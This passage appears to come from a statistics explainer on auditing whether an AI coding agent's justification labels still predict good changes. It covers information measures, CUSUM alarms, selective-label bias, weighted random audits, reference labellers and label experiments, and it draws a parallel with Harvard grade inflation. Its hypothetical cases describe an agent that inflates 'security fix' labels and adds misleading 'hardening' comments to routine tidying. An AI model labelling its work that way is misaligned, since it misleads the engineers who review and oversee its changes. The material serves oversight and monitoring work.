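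For the later quarter, $G$ is 17.4 with 3 degrees of freedom. The 5% cut-off is 7.8, and random labels would produce a value this high only about six times in 10,000. The label is statistically significant but nearly useless, since it raises the number of correct judgments only from 500 to 536. With the same proportions, $G$ would be 1.7 at 100 audits and 174 at 10,000, but the information would be 0.013 bits in both cases. A significance test can show whether the labels carry any information, but not whether they carry enough to be worth reading. A non-significant result from 100 audits also wouldn't show that the labels had stopped carrying information.

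Cramér's V is a common measure of association that doesn't grow with sample size. When one variable has only two values, V is the square root of $\chi^2/n$, where $\chi^2$ is Pearson's statistic, a close relative of $G$. It runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The V between label and worth falls from 0.46 to 0.13, but the V between label and approval is 0.44 in both quarters, so an analyst who had only the approval column would see no change in V.

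### Prediction with and without the label

For an engineer who reads the change as well as the label, the figure that matters is the conditional information. Since real changes have far too many visible features to tabulate, analysts estimate it through prediction. They train one model to predict an audited change's worth from its visible features, and a second model from the same features plus the label. They then compare the two on audited changes that neither model has seen. The label's contribution to a single prediction, in bits, is

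$$\log_2 \frac{\text{probability of the true outcome, with the label}}{\text{probability of the true outcome, without it}},$$

and the average over many changes estimates the conditional information.

Suppose predicting from the features alone gives a 60% chance that a change is good, and adding the label "security fix" raises this to 80%. If the change is good, the label contributes $\log_2(0.8/0.6) = 0.42$ bits. If it's bad, the label makes the prediction worse and contributes $\log_2(0.2/0.4) = -1$ bit. If 80% of such changes are good, the average is 0.13 bits. If only 60% are, the average is about −0.15 bits, so predictions that use the label are worse on average than predictions from the features alone.

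The models must be tested on changes they weren't trained on, because adding any variable, even a random one, tends to improve a model's fit to its training data. The result also depends on how good the models are. If the first model uses the features poorly, the second may do better even when the label only repeats them. A crude second model can miss information that the label does add. In the earlier example, where "security fix" was a good sign in the login code and a bad sign elsewhere, a model that only added up the effects of the label and the files would give a figure of 0 bits, although the true figure is 1 bit.

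The features should also include only what the engineer can see before deciding. If the analyst included the results of tests that run only after approval, for example, the label might seem redundant even though it was useful to the engineer at the time.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove a limit on how much such information can improve accuracy. Their subject is a monitor that reads an AI model's written reasoning, but the inequality applies equally to labels. If an ideal reader's accuracy rises by $\delta$ when it sees the extra signal, then

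$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2I},$$

where $I$ is the conditional information in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). No information therefore means no gain. If the two quarters' labels were all the engineer could see, the limits would be 48 and 13 percentage points, compared with actual gains of 20 and 3.6. The limit is loose, and it applies to an ideal reader, so a high figure doesn't guarantee that a particular engineer benefits.

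The Brier score gives another view of the same loss. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting good as 1 and bad as 0, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25 in both quarters. Predicting each label's true share of good changes improves on this by an amount called the resolution:

$$\text{resolution} = \sum_l p(l)\,(w_l - \bar{w})^2,$$

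where $w_l$ is the share of good changes with label $l$ and $\bar{w}$ is the share overall. Resolution falls from 0.053 to 0.004. Dividing it by 0.25 gives the square of Cramér's V, so in this case the two measures are equivalent.

Unlike mutual information, the Brier score can also measure how much a reader loses by trusting outdated label meanings. An engineer who still used the old shares for all four labels in the later quarter, assuming for example that 90% of security fixes and 70% of bug fixes were good, would score 0.338. That's much worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the labels.

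### Detecting the change as it happens

A quarterly comparison may come months after the labels have failed. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every audit instead. The analyst specifies a normal state and a bad state, and the chart adds up evidence for the bad one. As *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) explains, the standard form, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is

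$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \log \frac{f_1(y_t)}{f_0(y_t)}\right),$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the probabilities of the latest observation $y_t$ in the normal and bad states. The total never falls below zero, so a long good period can't build up credit that hides a later decline. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Changes labelled "security fix" might be 90% good in the normal state and 53% good in the bad state. A good change then adds $\ln(0.53/0.9) = -0.53$ and a bad one adds $\ln(0.47/0.1) = 1.55$. The ratio of their sizes is close to 1 to 3, so the engineer could keep a simple tally that subtracts 1 for each good security fix and adds 3 for each bad one. The engineer can calculate exactly how this tally behaves.

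| Alarm when the tally reaches | Average audits before a false alarm (90% good) | Average audits before detection (53% good) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92 | 6 |
| 10 | 949 | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 6 to 10 makes false alarms ten times rarer and delays detection by only five audits. These figures assume the normal rate is right. If 80% of security fixes had been good all along, the tally with a threshold of 10 would raise a false alarm every 80 audits on average. Gomon (2022) warns in *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on charts for monitoring medical outcomes, that wrong parameters can also cause long delays in detection.

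No single threshold suits every log. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), a guide to software for disease surveillance, recommends estimating the false-alarm probability under normal conditions, for instance by simulating many series in which nothing changes and counting the alarms. In its example with categorical data, a threshold of 2 kept the chance of any false alarm over 56 time points below 10%. *KAISEN* (2026), which monitored the fairness of medical risk models, tried three thresholds and recommended none of them as a default. It argues that users should first decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then calibrate the chart on normal data from their own population. It also warns against aiming for zero false alarms, because a faulty model would keep scoring patients while the chart slowly reached its threshold.

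Without audits, a company can't tell from label shares alone whether the labels have become less informative or the agent's work has changed. The population stability index, a popular tool for monitoring these shares, compares a new batch with a reference period. Between the two quarters it is 1.70, far above the customary alarm level of 0.2, but it would also be 1.70 if the agent had really moved to security work.

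The index is also unreliable in small batches. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested it for 30 simulated days on data that never changed. The index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 with batches of 100 and on fewer than two with batches of 200. Those tests split the data into ten bins. The index would be less noisy with only four labels, but false alarms would still be a problem in a small team's daily log. Singh also recommends a stricter cut-off, known as a Bonferroni correction, to reduce false alarms from other detectors. The study's detailed counts don't support this, since they are the same with and without the correction.

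Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, separates a change in the mix of inputs from a change in what the inputs mean. The method asks how much information a record contains about whether it came from the old period or the new one, and splits the answer into two parts. Applied to the two quarters, with $Z$ for the quarter, it gives

$$I(Z;L,W) = I(Z;L) + I(Z;W \mid L) = 0.269 + 0.029 \text{ bits}.$$

The first part reflects the different mix of labels. Only the second shows that the labels' relation to worth has changed, and it is about a tenth as large. A detector that responds to any change would therefore react mostly to the first part, which could have a harmless cause. A large second part doesn't necessarily mean the labels have become less informative, since their relation to worth could have become stronger. The analyst still has to compare how much information the labels carry in the two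 periods.

In Oda's tests on artificial data, a detector that monitored only the inputs missed every change in meaning. Oda's method had no false alarms and no misses in 40 runs, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9%. It needed between 500 and 1,650 records to detect a change, even with every outcome known. When outcomes arrived 2,000 records late, the method detected changes in meaning 2,000 records later, but the delay did not affect how soon it detected changes in the label shares. In a log where outcomes are known only after months, a warning about the label shares will come long before anyone can tell whether it matters.

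Checking repeatedly also creates false alarms. An analyst who runs a 5% significance test every week on labels that never change should expect two or three false alarms a year. Oda found that, in borderline cases, repeated testing reached a verdict in 63% of runs, with the verdicts split almost evenly between the two possible answers. A method designed for continuous checking gave no verdict in such cases, but took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to detect clear changes.

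### Reasons in free text

Many AI systems write their reasons as a sentence or a paragraph instead of choosing from a list. Almost every reason is then unique, so counting them no longer works. Comparing predictions made with and without the reason still works if the predictor is a language model that can read it.

The result then depends on the reader. An encrypted reason might contain everything about a change, but nobody without the key could use it. Researchers therefore measure usable information, which limits the reader to a chosen family of models $\mathcal{V}$. If $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C)$ is the lowest average log loss that any model in the family can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $C$, the usable information that a reason $R$ adds is

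$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid C) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R, C).$$

The REV measure from Chen and colleagues is a version of this in which $C$ is a sentence that merely restates the question and answer. They train one language model to predict the answer from this restatement and another to predict it from the restatement plus the reason. A reason's score is the log-probability of the answer under the second model minus its log-probability under the first. The score is positive if the reason adds support, near zero if it adds nothing, and negative if it points to a different answer.

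REV can give a high score to a reason for a wrong answer if the reason adds new information that supports that answer. Chen and colleagues present this as intended, since they want to measure support separately from accuracy. For an approval log, what the score measures therefore depends on the choice of $Y$. If $Y$ is the engineer's decision, the score shows how well the reason predicts approval, and a persuasive but empty reason can score well. Testing whether the reasons help identify good changes requires setting $Y$ to the audited worth of each change.

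REV can also overrate reasons that give the answer away. *RORA* tested it on yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. REV scored human-written supporting facts at −0.038 and a bare statement of the answer at 0.147. The RORA method uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer, generates alternatives to those words, and trains the final predictor to ignore the revealing words. It scored the facts at 0.115 and the bare answer at 0.038. It also ranked the reasons written by four language models in the same order as human judges did.

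This kind of leakage is a problem when whoever writes the reason already knows the answer it will be scored against. An agent doesn't know what an audit will find, so if "this change is safe" predicts good audit results beyond what the code shows, the sentence is informative even if it explains little. Applying RORA's filter to audited worth might therefore remove real information.

Other researchers have scored individual reasons, and even individual steps within them. *Chart-RVR* (2025) measured how much a model's written reasoning about a chart changed the probability that a second model gave the correct answer. When the first model had simply been prompted to think step by step, its reasoning lowered that probability, even though the study scored only cases that the first model had answered correctly.

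Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, removed one step at a time from explanations of whether a news claim was true. In explanations that reached the correct verdict, about 43% of the steps made the model less confident in it. The figure was about 42% for explanations that reached the wrong verdict, so it hardly distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Most steps had an effect close to zero, so whether it was positive or negative may mean little.

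### What a category leaves out

A log with both written reasons and labels raises one more possibility, which is that the reasons are informative and the labels discard what they contain. Robertson gives an exact formula for this loss. It applies when someone assigns the category from the text alone, by a fixed rule. Robertson's formula concerns information about an AI worker's task, but the same identity holds for worth. If $T$ is the text and $L$ the label derived from it, the loss is

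$$I(W;T) - I(W;L) = I(W;T \mid L),$$

the information that the text still adds once the reader knows the label. The loss is zero if texts with the same label all imply the same chance that the change is good. Reducing a long text to one of four labels can therefore be harmless, if everything it leaves out is irrelevant to worth.

Suppose that in the later quarter, 300 of the 600 changes labelled "security fix" had a text naming a specific vulnerability, and 249 of these were good. The other 300 had only a general remark about safety, and 69 of them were good. Both groups have the same label, which carries 0.013 bits about worth. A reader who noticed whether the text named a vulnerability would have 0.18 bits, slightly more than the labels provided in the first quarter. The agent's reasons would then still be useful, and the problem would be that the labels are too coarse to record the difference.

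Analysts can introduce the same loss when they use a language model to sort written reasons into categories. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5 with human researchers. One researcher was broadly satisfied with the model's categories but noticed that it had merged several human codes into a single theme that didn't fully capture the response. It had also treated two responses identically that the researcher had distinguished. This is one person's comment on a subset of responses, but analysts can check their own categories by comparing how well two models predict audited worth, one given the full text and the other only the categories. If the model given the full text predicts much better, the categories have left out something that matters.

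## What an approval log cannot show without audits or experiments

The figures for the two quarters came from auditors who checked every change, including the ones the engineer had rejected. A company usually learns how a change turned out only if someone merges it, so an ordinary log has outcomes for approved changes but not for rejected ones.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where "labels" means the known outcomes, not reasons like "security fix". Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as the leading example. A researcher can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released that defendant. Medical researchers have long studied a related problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026).

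### How selection hides a useful label

Suppose in the first quarter the engineer approved 95 of the 100 security fixes and picked out the 120 most promising of the 400 cleanups.

| Label | Proposed | Good among proposed | Approved | Good among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "security fix" | 100 | 90 (90%) | 95 | 88 (93%) |
| "cleanup" | 400 | 100 (25%) | 120 | 96 (80%) |

The gap between the labels is 65 percentage points among the proposed changes and 13 among the approved ones. For these two labels, the mutual information between label and worth is 0.215 bits over all 500 changes, but 0.024 bits over the 215 approved. An analyst who had only the approved changes would wrongly conclude that the label was nearly useless, because the engineer had already removed most of the bad cleanups. The error grows as the engineer gets better at rejecting bad changes. A perfect engineer would approve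 only good changes, so every label would look 100% good and carry zero bits.

The engineer's choice of which changes to approve can even make the worse label look better. If the 60 security fixes that the engineer rejected in the later quarter were all bad, and the 15 approved cleanups included all 12 good ones, then 59% of approved security fixes and 80% of approved cleanups would be good. Among all proposed changes, the figures would be 53% for security fixes and 24% for cleanups.

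Acting on such numbers is risky. If an engineer saw that 80% of approved cleanups were good and started approving all of them, 280 more changes would get in per quarter, and only four of those would be good. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a decision-maker who retrains a model only on accepted cases can end up as far as possible from the model that complete data would produce, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. In a talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat of the payments company Stripe describes a fraud model that was trained a year after its predecessor went live and performed much worse. He attributes this mainly to the first model, which had blocked the payments that the second one needed to learn from.

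### What the analyst can recover without new data

Without assumptions about the rejected changes, the log gives only a range for the share of changes that are good. Anywhere from none to all of the 280 rejected cleanups could be good, so the true share of good cleanups is between 24% and 94%. For security fixes, which had five rejections, the share is between 88% and 93%. The ranges overlap, so the log doesn't establish which label is the better sign of a good change. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops this approach for estimates of extreme losses, and uses the width of the range to decide which missing outcomes are most worth collecting.

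An approval log can give a single answer only if the analyst assumes something about how the engineer chose which cases to approve. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that a decision rule's accuracy and fairness can be estimated exactly if, among cases with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. The analyst can then give more weight to approved cases that resemble rejected ones. But an engineer who reads the code notices things that no log records, and these may affect both the approval and the outcome. The method also needs every kind of case to have some chance of approval. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), this is rarely a reasonable assumption, because experts consistently reject the cases they find obvious. If the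 engineer never approves a cleanup that touches the payment system, the log has no approved cases of that kind to reweight.

A lender's experiment shows how large the error can be. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of those loans, 66% went bad, against 39% of the loans it had accepted in the normal way. (Selection on the scale recorded in the data can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The data probably omit many rejections, since Monedo had historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants.)

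The researchers then tried to predict how well a scoring model would rank the borrowers who received the random loans, without using data from those loans. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the typical error was 0.123 when they used accepted loans as they were and 0.128 when they reweighted them. A third method, which kept the rejected applications and repeatedly filled in their outcomes at random according to earlier risk scores, reduced the error to 0.011. But Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so the recorded features explained the decisions unusually well, and an engineer's judgment would be harder to reconstruct.

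Differences between reviewers can help too. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, then has a model detain more of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) uses the same variation. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses the nearly random assignment of New York City judges to estimate each racial group's average risk of misconduct, including people whom judges had detained.

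Suppose the company assigns the maintenance agent's cleanups at random to three engineers, 100 each. The strictest approves 30, of which 24 are good. The second approves 60 and the third 90, and in each case 25 of those approved are good. Because the number of good cleanups levels off at 25, the analyst can infer that about a quarter of all cleanups are good, even though no engineer approved everything. The analyst couldn't have learned this from the strictest engineer's log alone. The method fails if engineers choose which changes to review, or if all of them are strict.

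### Auditing a random sample

A more dependable remedy is to check some of the rejected changes. For code this is often fairly easy, because an expert can run a rejected change on a test system without merging it. The audit sample must include both approved and rejected changes, chosen at random. The expert shouldn't see the agent's label or the engineer's decision. Someone who reads "security fix" first may judge the change more kindly, and the audit would then repeat the bias it was supposed to measure. The engineer shouldn't know in advance which changes the expert will check.

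The company can audit some groups more heavily than others as long as it records each change's chance of selection. In the later quarter, when cleanups were rare, auditing 25 changes with each label would give a much better comparison than a simple random sample of 100, but each audited security fix would then stand for 24 changes and each cleanup for only two. To correct for this, the analyst weights each audited change by the inverse of its chance of selection. The estimated share of good changes with label $l$ is

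$$\hat{w}_l = \frac{\sum_i W_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i},$$

where the sums cover the audited changes with that label, $W_i$ is 1 if change $i$ is good and 0 if it's bad, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of selection.

Suppose the company audits one in eight of the cleanups approved in the first quarter and one in four of those rejected, and the sample is typical.

| Cleanups | Number | Audited | Found good | Weight | Estimated good |
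|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 120 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 96 |
| Rejected | 280 | 70 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 400 | 85 | 13 | | 100 (25%) |

The weighted estimate is 25%, which is correct, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Without the weights, the estimate would be 13 out of 85, or 15%.

The estimate of how many good cleanups the engineer wrongly rejected is much less reliable, because it depends on a single good change found in the audit. If the audit had found none, the estimate would have been zero, and two would have made it eight. Cancer screening studies have the same problem, since doctors usually recommend a biopsy only above a certain test score. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that statistical corrections for the missing biopsies fail when the test misses few cases. The problem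 gets worse when each audited change represents more rejected ones. If the company audited only one in 40 rejected cleanups, it would check seven, and about one time in ten it would find a good one. That one change would count as 40 and raise the estimate for all cleanups from 24% to 34%.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has for years audited a random sample of tax returns alongside its targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg et al., 2022) reports that the sample includes about 15,000 returns a year, selected from groups defined by income and tax credits. The IRS uses this sample, not the targeted audits, to estimate how much individuals underreport and to train one of its main risk models. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid what they owe.

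Henderson and colleagues tested a way to combine the two programmes. Their method groups returns by predicted risk, draws more heavily from the riskier groups, and weights the results by the inverse of each return's chance of selection. It gave unbiased estimates of underreporting and recovered about as much money as methods that concentrated on the riskiest returns, but its estimates varied more from sample to sample. Estimates from a predictive model were substantially biased without any random selection, but even a little randomness greatly reduced the bias. Insurers typically investigate the most suspicious claims, so they can learn the wrong signs of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that they use a similar method and pick claims at random, with probabilities proportional to predicted risk.

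### Approving some changes at random

Sometimes an expert can't tell whether a candidate is worthwhile until it has been tried. For example, an auditor can't check whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that the bank never made. The alternative to an audit is to approve a few candidates that the reviewer would otherwise reject and see what happens.

In Manapat's invented example, a fraud model would block 100,000 of a million payments, but the system lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each represents 20 payments the model would have blocked, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored too low to block, so the model catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Manapat prefers to let through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few that are almost surely fraud.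 The number of payments each one represents then varies, so the system has to record each payment's probability of being let through.

These experiments cost money and sometimes harm other people. About 1,300 of Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind on their payments. For a maintenance agent, random approval might be reasonable for rejected cleanups in an internal tool, if engineers can undo them in minutes and someone monitors the result. It would be reckless for changes to login code or for anything that deletes customer data. Doctors face similar limits. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that giving every patient the same definitive test may not be clinically or ethically appropriate.

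If the company excludes dangerous changes from random approval, their chance of random approval is zero, and no weighting can correct for that. The results then apply only to the kinds of change that were eligible. For the others, the company has to rely on expert inspection or accept a range instead of a single estimate. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the real outcome for each accepted case and a pessimistic estimate, within an assumed range, for each rejected one. In their simulated lending market, this worked nearly as well as learning from every outcome. However, the guarantee depends on the assumed range being accurate, and it weakens as the range widens or rejections increase.

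### Whether the work itself has changed

Between the two quarters, the agent's approval rate rose, and "security fix" went from 10% of its labels to 60%. The agent might have improved, or the company might have given it more security work. The audits found that half of the changes were good in both quarters, which rules out improvement. But the company could still have given it more security work without changing that overall share.

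To check, the company can have a reference labeller, a fixed panel or model, label old and new changes by the same written definitions. The analyst draws changes at random from both quarters, removes the agent's label and stated reason, the date and the engineer's decision, and shuffles the changes together. Without shuffling, a panel that labelled the old changes first might gradually become more generous, and the analyst would mistake this for a change in the work.

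Suppose the reference labeller calls 10% of the first quarter's changes and 15% of the later quarter's "security fix". If $p$ is the agent's share of security fixes and $r$ is the reference labeller's, the rise splits into

$$p_2 - p_1 = (r_2 - r_1) + \big[(p_2 - r_2) - (p_1 - r_1)\big] = 5 + 45 \text{ points}.$$

Five of the 50 points come from a real change in the work, and the other 45 are label inflation. If the 600 changes the agent labeled as security fixes include all 150 real ones, and 90% of those are still good, then only 41% of the other 450 are good, which explains why the label now carries so little information. With 500 changes from each quarter in the shuffled sample, the 95% confidence interval for the real change is about 1 to 9 points, so inflation accounts for at least 41.

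Researchers have used this approach on American hospitals. In the 1980s Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began paying hospitals a fixed amount per patient according to diagnosis, and the average recorded severity rose. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) had a national sample of 7,887 patient charts coded again and found that about two thirds of the rise between 1986 and 1987 was real. Their follow-up, *Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (1991), found that only half of the next year's 3.3% rise was real, and that hospitals' coding had shifted relative to a consistent standard. Other researchers have split the growth of ratings on an online marketplace in a similar way.

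Inflation in this sense needn't involve false labels. Carter and colleagues attributed most of the unexplained third in the first study to more complete coding, which can mean that hospitals were recording real conditions they had previously left out. An agent that used to overlook its own security fixes could also start labelling them properly. The analyst can't distinguish this from false labelling using totals alone, and should compare the two sets of labels change by change. In the example, the reference labeller would call at least 450 of the agent's 600 security fixes something else.

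### Where a reference labeller can go wrong

Ordinary mistakes by the reference labeller make real change look smaller. Suppose it recognizes only 60% of real security fixes and wrongly applies the label to 5% of other changes. If it labels 10% of changes as security fixes in one quarter and 15% in another, the true shares would be 9.1% and 18.2%, a difference of about 9 points instead of 5. The analyst can correct for this if experts have measured the error rates on a subsample, but should check that the rates are the same in both quarters.

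A bias that the reference labeller shares with the agent is more serious. If both are versions of the same language model, the same wording may influence both sets of labels. Suppose the agent has learned to add comments about "hardening" and "unsafe input" to routine tidying. The reference labeller might then put the later quarter's share at 40%, and the analyst would conclude that 30 points of the 50-point increase were real. Hiding the agent's label doesn't help, because the comments are in the change itself.

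A company can test for this by having human experts label a random part of the shuffled sample. If the experts arrive at 10% and 15%, the model's other 25 points are bias. A model from another developer is a weaker check, since different models may have learned similar habits from similar data. The company can also add the agent's new style of comment to old cleanups, without changing what the code does, and see whether the reference labeller changes its answer. If it often does, its count for the later quarter is unreliable.

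The list of labels may also change. Carter and colleagues traced part of the rise in recorded severity to changes in the software that sorted patients into payment groups. Similarly, the company might have widened "security fix" between the two quarters to include updates to outdated libraries. The reference labeller should then apply both definitions to both quarters. Suppose it gets these results:

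| Definition | First quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 15% |
| New | 18% | 25% |

Under the old definition, changes in the work account for 5 points, and the wider definition adds another 10 in the later quarter. If we start with the definition instead, it adds 8 points in the earlier quarter, and changes in the work account for 7. Either way, these two causes explain 15 of the 50 points and leave 35 as inflation.

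### Whether reviewers rely on the label

An approval log doesn't show whether the label influences the engineer. In the later quarter the engineer approved 90% of security fixes and 30% of cleanups, but might have made the same decisions from the code alone. The log can't separate these two possibilities if the label and the code would usually lead to the same decision.

An experiment can measure how much a label affects approval. For each change that the agent labels "security fix", a random draw determines whether the engineer sees that label, no label, or "cleanup". If each group has 100 changes, the engineer might approve 90 with the original label, 60 with no label and 45 with "cleanup". Because the groups were assigned at random, the 30-point difference between the first two estimates the effect of showing the label, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 41 points.

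Hiding a label and swapping it for another test slightly different things. An engineer who notices that a label is missing may read the code more carefully, so hiding it measures the effect of that extra care as well as the effect of the label. A swapped label looks normal, so swapping isolates the effect of the label's wording. But swapping deceives the engineer and could get a bad change approved. A company should therefore test on copies of changes, have someone else make the real decisions, and tell its engineers in advance that such tests happen. If it swaps labels too often, engineers will stop trusting them, which changes the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

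The label also has to be hidden in the title and description of a change, where agents often repeat it. Otherwise, engineers in the no-label group may still see it. To reduce the role of luck, two engineers can review the same change, with random assignment deciding who sees which label. No one should review the same change twice, because they might remember it.

Relying on a label is sensible if the label is informative, so the company should also audit the changes in the experiment. Suppose 53 of the 100 changes in each group are good. With the label visible, the engineer approves 49 good changes and 41 bad ones, getting 55 of the 100 decisions right. Without the label, the engineer approves 42 good changes and 18 bad ones, getting 71 right. The label therefore lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 29. In the first quarter, when 90% of security fixes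 were good, the same reliance might well have helped. Researchers have used similar designs to study how people respond to explanations from AI systems.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions alone | How often the agent uses each label, and how approval rates differ between labels | Whether the changes are good, and whether the label affects the decision |
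| Outcomes for approved changes | How many bad changes the engineer approved under each label, and a range for each label's true share of good changes | The worth of rejected changes, and often even which label is the better sign |
| Random audits, with weights | How much information the labels carry about worth, and roughly how many good changes the engineer rejects | Whether the mix of work has changed, which takes a reference labeller, and whether the engineer relies on the labels |
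| Label experiments | Whether the labels change decisions and, with audits, whether they improve them | Why the agent chose those labels |

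## Observation of grades and marketplace ratings

Universities and online marketplaces have labelled people's work for years, and their records can show what happens when people benefit from a favourable label. A grade or star rating differs from a justification label because someone else assigns it after the work is done. But prize committees, employers and customers use it much as the engineer uses "security fix", to choose between candidates they can't inspect closely. As with justification labels, when the favourable label becomes more common, the record alone doesn't show whether the work improved.

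### A grades at Harvard

In October 2025, Harvard College's dean of undergraduate education published a report on its grades, *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025). It puts the share of A's at 24% of all grades in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. The share rose slowly in the early 2010s and faster later in the decade, jumped during the year of remote teaching, and then levelled off. *A proposal for updating grading policies* (Harvard College, 2026) gives a faculty subcommittee's count of letter grades only, in which two thirds are A's and almost 85% are A or A-minus.

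The share of A's has risen more in some departments than on average. *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026), an opinion article by a Harvard philosophy professor, reports that A's made up 30% of grades in philosophy courses in 2015–16, 44% three years later, 54% in 2020–21 and 66% in 2025–26.

A rising share of A's doesn't by itself mean that grades carry less information. The entropy of whether a grade is an A was 0.80 bits in 2005 and 0.97 bits in both 2015 and 2025, because entropy is highest when half of the work gets an A. But an A placed work in the top quarter in 2005 and only in the top three fifths in 2025. It may still separate adequate work from inadequate work, and the professors Claybaugh surveyed say that grades show whether work meets expectations but distinguish little beyond that.

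Averaging many grades recovers some of the lost detail. Harvard College compared two ways of ranking its 2025 graduates: grade point average (GPA), in which an A counts as 4.0, and average percentile rank. Percentile rank records where a student placed within each course and gives tied students the average of the places they share. In a course with 101 students, an A shared by 24 students gives each a percentile rank of 0.885, and an A shared by 60 gives each 0.705. The two rankings had a correlation of about 94%, so GPA gives nearly the same order for most students.

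The GPA fails mainly at the top. The cutoff for the highest honours was 3.989 in 2025, and eligibility now depends on GPAs to five decimal places. The subcommittee considers differences that small to be mostly noise. A prize for the student with the highest GPA has had more and more winners because so many students tie at 4.0. The 94% correlation doesn't show that either ranking predicts anything beyond grades, since both summarise the same professors' judgments. Testing that would require a later outcome, such as how the students did in graduate school.

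Some readers of transcripts have turned to other evidence. Prize committees told Claybaugh that they use confidential letters to tell which of the many A students stood out. Admissions officers and employers told Harvard College that transcripts no longer give them useful information, and that they rely instead on informal networks, which favours students with connections. These changes are only indirect evidence that grades predict less, as was employers' move away from relying on tailored cover letters.

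### Whether the students improved

Claybaugh infers grade inflation from the college's definition of an A, which requires "exceptional quality", and from professors' opinions. Nearly all the professors surveyed were seriously concerned about grading, and about half said they could not give students the grades they had earned. They are experienced judges, but nobody had asked them to grade old and new work side by side without knowing the dates.

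In The Harvard Crimson's *‘Soul-Crushing’: Students Slam Harvard’s Grade Inflation Report* (2025), students objected that the report misrepresented their academic experience. Claybaugh's own figures support them on effort, because students reported 6.30 hours of work outside class per course in spring 2025, up from 5.55 in spring 2015. But longer hours don't necessarily mean better work. The report also describes students who arrive with less practice at reading difficult prose and struggle with texts that students finished easily ten years ago.

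A sudden change in the other direction is more telling. Fox News, citing the student newspaper, reports that A's fell from 60.2% of grades in 2024–25 to 53.4% in the following fall term, during which Claybaugh's report came out. Students can hardly have become that much worse in a few months, so professors probably raised their standards. If standards can tighten that fast, a gradual loosening over 20 years is easy to believe. (The comparison sets a full year against one term, so the season may explain part of the drop.)

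The cleanest test would hold achievement fixed. Suppose a course has used the same final exam and marking scheme for ten years. The analyst compares the course grades of students who scored 80 out of 100 in different years. If they averaged a B-plus in 2015 and an A-minus in 2025, standards fell, whatever happened to the average exam score. If they got a B-plus in both years but more students now score 90, the students improved. The exam serves the same purpose as the reference labeller in the maintenance agent's case, and it has similar weaknesses. Old questions leak, making later students look better than they are, and a course grade may also reward essays or projects that the exam doesn't cover.

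Harvard College has a different answer to students who say they have improved, which is that it wouldn't justify more A's. Its subcommittee distinguishes mastery, which is absolute, from distinction, which is relative to other students. The college reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction", so if everyone's work improves, the bar for an A should rise too. An A-minus certifies mastery, and Rinard notes that in theory every student could earn one. If they all did, the grade would be accurate but constant. (The faculty has since voted to limit A's, and Harvard FAS, the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, says there will be no cap on grades of A-minus or below.)

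The distinction also matters for justification labels. Whether a change is a "security fix" depends only on the change itself, so every change in a batch could deserve the label. "Urgent" mostly compares a change with whatever else is waiting. If an agent calls 60% of its changes urgent, the label is nearly useless for deciding what to review first, even if each change would have counted as urgent in a quieter month. An analyst who finds that a label's share is rising therefore has to know which kind of label it is before calling the rise inflation.

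### Star ratings in five marketplaces

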